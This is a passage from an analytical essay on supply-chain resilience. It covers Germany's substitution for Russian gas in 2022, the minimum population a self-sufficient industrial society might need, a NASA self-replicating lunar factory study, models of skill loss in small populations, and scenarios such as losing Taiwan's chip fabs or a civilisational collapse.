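| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if gas falls by 30% | Output lost if gas falls by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 23% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 11% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

An elasticity of substitution of 0.1 implies a loss less than a tenth as large as an elasticity of zero does, even though an engineer might reasonably describe 0.1 as "almost no substitution". Industrialists who saw no way to run individual furnaces and reactors without gas could be right about each one and still badly overestimate the loss to the economy, because other plants could close, burn oil or buy in the product they had used gas to make.

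Russian gas deliveries to Germany through the main pipeline stopped at the end of August 2022. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann reviewed the outcome in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). Germany replaced much of the Russian gas with gas from other countries and cut its consumption by about 20%. Industry used 26% less and households 17% less. Energy-intensive industries cut production sharply, but industrial production as a whole held up, and Germany had only a mild recession that winter. Chemical companies made less ammonia and imported more, which saved gas without depriving their customers.

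Moll and Schularick had helped write the original estimate, so they were evaluating their own forecast. But the forecast of manageable losses was clearly much closer to the outcome than the forecasts of collapse. A mild recession after a 20% cut is consistent with an elasticity of about 0.1 or more.

Martin and colleagues cite an objection by François Geerolf, who calculated that the model behind the estimate requires gas prices to rise 35-fold. With an elasticity of 0.1, a 30% cut does raise the price by a factor of about (1/0.7)^10, or 35. In August 2022, the European benchmark price briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour, roughly 15 times its usual level in the 2010s. For the 20% cut that Germany actually made, the same calculation gives a ninefold rise, so the objection is much weaker when applied to what happened than to the original scenario. Martin and colleagues also say that adjustment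 came largely through rationing and lost demand. Demand did fall substantially, but the German government never had to ration gas.

Germany was also helped by a mild winter and by having six months to fill its gas storage before deliveries stopped. But it still had plenty of gas in storage the following spring, so it would probably have survived an earlier cut-off too. The longer-term costs are harder to judge. German GDP fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024, and economists disagree about how much of that was due to expensive energy.

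The government also stopped a financial cascade. Uniper, Germany's largest gas importer, had promised gas to local utilities at fixed prices and had to buy replacement gas at many times the cost. It reported a loss of €40 billion for the first nine months of 2022, and the state took it over. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (Como, Fagnani and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of danger. In the model, firms borrow and fix their plans before they know what will go wrong, so trouble at a supplier can leave a healthy firm unable to repay its debts. Bankruptcies can make a temporary shortage last longer, because a firm that has closed can't resume deliveries when its inputs return.

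### When each side is right

Over hours or days, firms have almost no way to replace a missing input. Over a few months, it is still reasonable to assume that they can't replace many manufactured parts. Elliott and Jackson cite studies in which a shortage of one input reduced firms' use of the others over a quarter, while studies covering a year found that firms could partly replace inputs. Over several years, firms can redesign products and build plants, so the small losses in the long-run models become plausible for most goods.

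How quickly a lost input can be replaced depends on the type of input. Norwegian gas works in a German boiler as well as Russian gas, so Germany needed only pipelines, ships and money to switch. Nexperia's Chinese business needed about a year to replace the wafers for very simple chips. Even several years may not be enough to replace EUV mirrors.

Losing the main supplier of a specialised part does less damage when many other firms have the equipment to make it. In February 1997, a fire destroyed a factory of the Japanese company Aisin Seiki that made nearly all of Toyota's brake-fluid proportioning valves. Toyota kept at most a few days' stock and soon had to close most of its Japanese assembly plants. Nishiguchi and Beaudet's *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire* (1998) describes how more than 60 other firms, some of which had never made car parts, began producing the valves from Aisin's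 drawings. Production was close to normal within about ten days of the fire.

That rescue was possible because only one factory had burned down. The other firms had electricity, steel, machine tools and staff, and could put their own work aside. Germany's substitutes came from countries whose gas fields, ports and chemical plants were working normally, and Asian chipmakers could replace Qatari helium in 2026 because American producers still had some to sell. When a disaster damages many suppliers at once, the firms that would normally help need help themselves. The worst pairs in the Ecuadorian data are a small example, and a worldwide loss of electricity would be an extreme one. None of the successful adjustments since 2011 is good evidence of how supply chains would cope with a failure that widespread.

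## Could a technological society be smaller, or be rebuilt?

After a worldwide failure, the survivors would have to run advanced industry with fewer people and no outside help. Whether they could do so depends partly on the minimum population of a technological society, one that can make and renew its own advanced machines. Published estimates range from one million to one billion people.

### Counting the specialists

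In 2010, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross suggested that maintaining current living standards would take between 100 million and one billion people. His upper figure, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010), is roughly the population of North America, the EU, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. It is a cautious upper limit, because these places did most of the world's advanced manufacturing.

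He reached his lower figure by thinking about specialists. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reproduces his argument that civil aviation alone might need half a million people. Even a speciality with 500 experts has to train 20 new ones a year, plus future teachers and replacements for people who drop out. If half the population works and the average speciality needs 500 people, a country of 100 million can fill 100,000 specialities, while a colony of one million can fill only 1,000. The result depends heavily on the figure of 500, which Stross used only as an illustration, and on how many jobs one person can combine.

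The economist John Q (2025), in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, points out that the OECD countries had fewer than a billion people until 1980, yet they made nearly everything a modern economy needed apart from some raw materials. He estimates that about 600 million people could sustain today's American economy: 400 million Americans, 100 million foreigners who produce their imports, and 100 million more who supply those foreigners. The first figure is generous, since the United States has about 340 million people. But the foreign firms in his estimate also sell to the rest of the world, and without those sales a firm such as ASML would have to recover its research costs from far fewer machines.

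In the Marginal Revolution post, Tyler Cowen guessed that if the world had only one billion people, mostly from rich countries, they would be about 15% poorer than they are today. He thought a smaller world with today's mix of rich and poor would need many more people than that to maintain current living standards.

The Soviet bloc is probably the closest thing to a real test of whether a technological society could be smaller. Its roughly 400 million people built rockets, nuclear reactors and computers with limited access to Western goods. However, its chipmakers copied Western designs, used smuggled equipment and still fell years behind. This suggests that a few hundred million people can sustain most of an industrial economy, but it is weaker evidence of whether they could have invented its newest parts by themselves.

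### A million people on Mars

Estimates for a self-sufficient settlement on Mars are much lower. In *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species*, Musk puts the threshold at a million people, which would take 10,000 trips with 100 passengers per ship. He expected those trips to take 40 to 100 years. Smithsonian magazine's *A Million People on Mars May Not Be Wishful Thinking* describes a model by Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt in which the settlement reaches a million people and becomes self-sufficient within a century. Their study dealt mainly with growing enough food, which is far easier than making every machine.

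In *How to Industrialize Mars*, the physicist Casey Handmer (2018) lists the 27 most populous countries and picks out those that can make nearly all the technology in ships, fighter jets, rockets and computers. He concludes that a complete industrial economy needs a population in the hundreds of millions. Cuba, which has 11 million people, has not built one despite having plenty of reason to try.

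Handmer's comparison includes South Korea, which has 51 million people, even though its chip factories depend on Dutch machines and Japanese photoresist. By a strict definition, no country is self-sufficient, not even China, but most have never needed to make everything themselves.

Handmer's book of the same title (2018) defines self-sufficiency as making everything at least as fast as it breaks. A thousand people with enough time could make almost any single item, but they couldn't replace all their equipment before it wore out. He hopes that better processes and automation will reduce the necessary population from 100 million to one million. Each settler would then have to do the work of about a hundred people. Handmer repeats this hundredfold requirement in Palladium's *Why Starship Matters* (2025). One million is therefore more a target for automation than an estimate of what current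 technology needs.

A small population also has fewer people to share the cost of development. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *Import Substitution Is a Harsh Mistress* (2021) that a self-sufficient space colony would have high costs, perhaps only one producer in each industry, and little competition to improve quality. ASML's research from 2019 to 2025 cost less than €3 per person on Earth, but the same bill would come to €23,000 per person in a colony of one million. The colony could save most of that money by copying existing designs, but it would still have to build the factories.

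### How much of a factory could copy itself

In 1980, a NASA-sponsored summer study designed a factory that could reproduce itself on the Moon. The factory, described in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), would start from a 100-ton "seed" of robots and machinery. The robots would dig up lunar soil, extract useful elements, make parts and assemble them into more machinery (Freitas and Zachary, 1981).

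The main problem was closure, meaning how much of what it needed the factory could make for itself. Every new part may need another machine, and that machine has parts of its own. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each one adds an average of *m* new kinds. If *m* is less than 1, the total eventually settles at

1,000 / (1 − m)

The factory needs 2,000 kinds of part if *m* is 0.5 and 10,000 if *m* is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends. The study's chapter on *Feasibility* argues that closure must be possible because Earth's industry already makes all its own machines, but says the smallest self-sufficient "machine economy" is unknown.

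Raw materials were a separate problem. The study calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process to make one kilogram of itself:

| Mix of materials | Elements needed | Soil per kilogram for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Based on everything US industry used | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average non-fuel resources Americans used | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar factory's simplified design | 18 | 45 kg |

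In all three cases, 2 to 14 kg of soil provided more than 90% of the material. Rare elements account for the rest. For example, a machine that is 60% iron and 1% copper needs about 5 kg of soil per kilogram of machine for its iron, but about 750 kg for its copper.

These percentages measure weight, which makes closure look easier than it is. A ten-tonne tractor without its two kilograms of electronics is 99.98% complete by weight but may not start. Earlier studies of simpler space factories estimated closure at 90–96%. The missing 4–10%, which the NASA study called "vitamin parts", might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

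Handmer decides what to make first on Mars by dividing a product's weight by the difficulty of making it, because heavy goods are expensive to ship. Oxygen, fuel and building materials come first, followed by metals, electronics and eventually processors. A settlement could import many years' worth of chips in one cargo ship. Centauri Dreams (2017) describes a later lunar proposal that had a seed of only 8 tonnes and also relied on microelectronics from Earth.

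The NASA study allowed only about 7 tonnes for chipmaking equipment. That may have seemed plausible in 1980, but a single EUV machine now weighs more than the whole 100-ton seed. Simple chips need much less equipment. In 2021, Sam Zeloof, an American student, made one with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, using second-hand equipment and materials from commercial suppliers. In the essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern expects that without fabs people could make chips only by hand and in small quantities.

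Automation could reduce the number of workers needed. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese plan for a factory with a crew of 10 instead of about 750. If every workplace made the same 75-fold cut, Stross's 100 million would become about 1.3 million, close to Handmer's target. But the plan counted only the factory's crew, not the people who design the products, build the robots and train their successors.

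### Do small populations lose skills?

Some anthropologists think that a smaller population would also forget how to do things. *The Tasmania Effect* (Farrell, 2010) linked Stross's question to their work on Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's several thousand people had a much simpler set of tools than mainland Australians. Archaeological evidence shows that their ancestors had made bone tools and caught fish but stopped thousands of years earlier.

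In a 2004 paper, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained this with a model in which everyone in a population of *N* tries to copy its most skilled member. Most do worse, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The average change in skill per generation is

−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

where *a* is how much skill copying usually loses and *b* is how much the learners' results vary. A population smaller than exp(a/b − 0.577) gradually loses the skill. For a skill where *a*/*b* is 7, that threshold is about 620 people. For a harder one where *a*/*b* is 9, it is about 4,500.

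Farrell noted that the argument rested more on modelling than on evidence. Critics of the Tasmanian case add that people may have given up fishing because hunting seals and land animals was more productive, and that mainlanders may have invented some of their tools after the separation. Evidence from a single island isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in 2010 by comparing fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies. Five of them show both the pattern and its exceptions:

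| Society | Population | Kinds of fishing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | 13 |
| Yap | 4,800 | 43 |
| Trobriand Islands | 8,000 | 19 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | 55 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | 71 |

Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool, but Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula and only about five times as many kinds. The sample is only ten societies, and Hawaii is so much larger than the rest that it strongly affects the result. Studies of hunter-gatherers have often found that climate and the risk of running out of food predict tool complexity better than population does.

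Laboratory experiments have also had conflicting results. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people build virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. The larger groups were better at preserving the more complicated net design. But having more examples to copy doesn't help if learners can't tell why the best one works. In a 2019 experiment by Nicolas Fay and colleagues, people who could study paper aeroplanes by two or four predecessors made no progress from one generation to the next, while those with only one predecessor improved.

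All of this is hard to apply to industry. Engineers have drawings, textbooks and measuring instruments, which Henrich's model leaves out. But some modern skills belong to only a few hundred people, so the relevant population may be much smaller than the whole society. The evidence suggests that small, isolated groups find difficult skills harder to keep, though it doesn't establish a minimum population for making chips.

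### If Taiwan's fabs were lost

The destruction of Taiwan's chip factories would be a severe test, but it would leave most of the world's industry intact. Estimates of the damage differ mainly because they measure different things. In 2021, BCG and the American chip industry's association estimated that a one-year stoppage at Taiwan's foundries would cost electronics makers about $490 billion in revenue, and that replacing the foundries elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. In 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion in the first year, or 10% of world output, and that a blockade would cost 5%. Its figures include the effects of sanctions, lost trade and financial panic as well as missing chips.

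A rough calculation using Elliott and Jackson's short-run method gives a result between the two. Taiwan has about a fifth of the world's chipmaking capacity. If the shortage were shared evenly, losing that capacity would cut production of the $5 trillion of products that contain chips by a fifth, or about $1 trillion a year, which is a little under 1% of world output. If every product needed at least one chip that only Taiwan makes, the loss would approach $5 trillion, or over 4% of world output.

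In more pessimistic forecasts, chip production falls to its early-2000s level for about 15 years. Taken literally, this overstates the drop in volume. Chipmakers bought about 13 billion square inches of silicon wafers in 2025, up from roughly 5 billion a year in the early 2000s. Losing a fifth of capacity would leave enough to process about 10 billion, as much as the industry used around 2015. Output could fall further at first because Taiwan also supplies wafers and packaging to fabs elsewhere.

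The supply of the newest chips would suffer much more, since Taiwan makes most of them. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plant in Arizona could still make some, and ASML could keep building the EUV machines used to produce them. If Taiwan had 150 of these machines, replacing them would take just over three years at ASML's 2025 rate, assuming nobody else bought any. New fabs also take several years to build, and designers would have to rework many chips for other companies' processes.

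Skilled people might take longer to replace than machines. TSMC's best engineers work mostly in Taiwan, and some industry specialists think a new workforce would be at least a decade behind without them. Recovery therefore seems more likely to take five to ten years than three or fifteen, and it would probably be quicker if many of the engineers escaped.

During those years, the world would lack most of the newest processors, and data centres would grow slowly. But it would still have most of its older chips, its existing computers and the companies that make chipmaking equipment. Losing the newest products for a decade would be very expensive, but the world would still know how to make them.

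### Why a decline might not reverse

Pessimists expect decay to affect the whole society, including the institutions that would organise a recovery. The best-known theory comes from a 1988 book by the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, which Davies (2024) summarises in *From Regions to the World*. In his account, societies solve problems by adding administrators, rules and specialists. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less and eventually become more of a burden than a benefit. The society then has little spare capacity for the next shock and may break down into something simpler. New sources of energy or deliberate simplification can postpone this.

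Chip research does show diminishing returns. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But the benefits have been enormous, and Tainter's theory predicts a breakdown only when the costs of extra complexity exceed the benefits. Nobody can reliably predict when a whole society will reach that point.

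Davies adds that earlier collapses, such as those of the Maya cities and the Late Bronze Age Mediterranean, were regional. Other civilisations carried on, and people in the ruined region could eventually learn from them. The Greeks, for example, lost writing for roughly four centuries after the Bronze Age palaces fell, then adapted the Phoenician alphabet. Davies considers recovery from a collapse of today's connected world unlikely because it might leave no other civilisation to learn from.

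The analyst Samo Burja expects a slower decline. In *The End of Industrial Society* (Palladium, 2021), he argues that industry depends on unwritten knowledge that disappears when the people who built a system retire. Official statistics might hide the decline. Burja imagines wealth shrinking by 1% a year for a century while reported GDP grows by 2%. By the end, the reported figure would be about 20 times too high. He thinks such a society would probably lose modern consumer processors but keep cars.

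Unwritten knowledge can disappear. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, in 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records and hardly any of the original staff. Engineers failed for years to reproduce the material before discovering that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential. They eventually succeeded, which counts against Burja's claim that such knowledge is gone for good without the people who built the system. His broader forecast is hard to test because he expects the evidence of decline to be misleading.

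### What survivors could build on

Some ruined economies have recovered quickly, which suggests that a technological society might be rebuilt. West German industrial production was about a third of its 1936 level in 1946 but had passed the 1936 level by 1950. Japan took until about 1951 to regain its mid-1930s output. Both countries still had engineers, libraries and a surprising amount of working machinery. They also had American aid and foreign suppliers, so their recoveries are weaker evidence that societies could recover from a collapse that reached every country.

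Survivors of a worldwide disaster would at least know what was possible. They could take working machines apart, melt down scrap instead of mining ore, and return to older chip designs. Chips from the 1980s can control machine tools and power stations. The survivors could then improve their equipment in stages, as the industry did originally, without repeating most of the failed experiments.

A permanent loss would require several kinds of failure at once. Production would have to stop on every continent for longer than a working life. In Stross's example of 500 experts, 20 of whom retire each year, 300 would still be working after ten years if no replacements were trained, and none after 25. Most machines, including the old ones, would have to wear out in the same period. Farms would have to produce too little to feed anyone but farmers, although yields without industrial inputs might still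 be more than half of today's.

The survivors would also have to lose the written instructions, which could happen within a few decades. Companies keep most of their drawings, software and process settings on computers, and hard drives often fail within a decade or so. If chip production stopped for 30 years, many of the instructions for restarting it could be unreadable.
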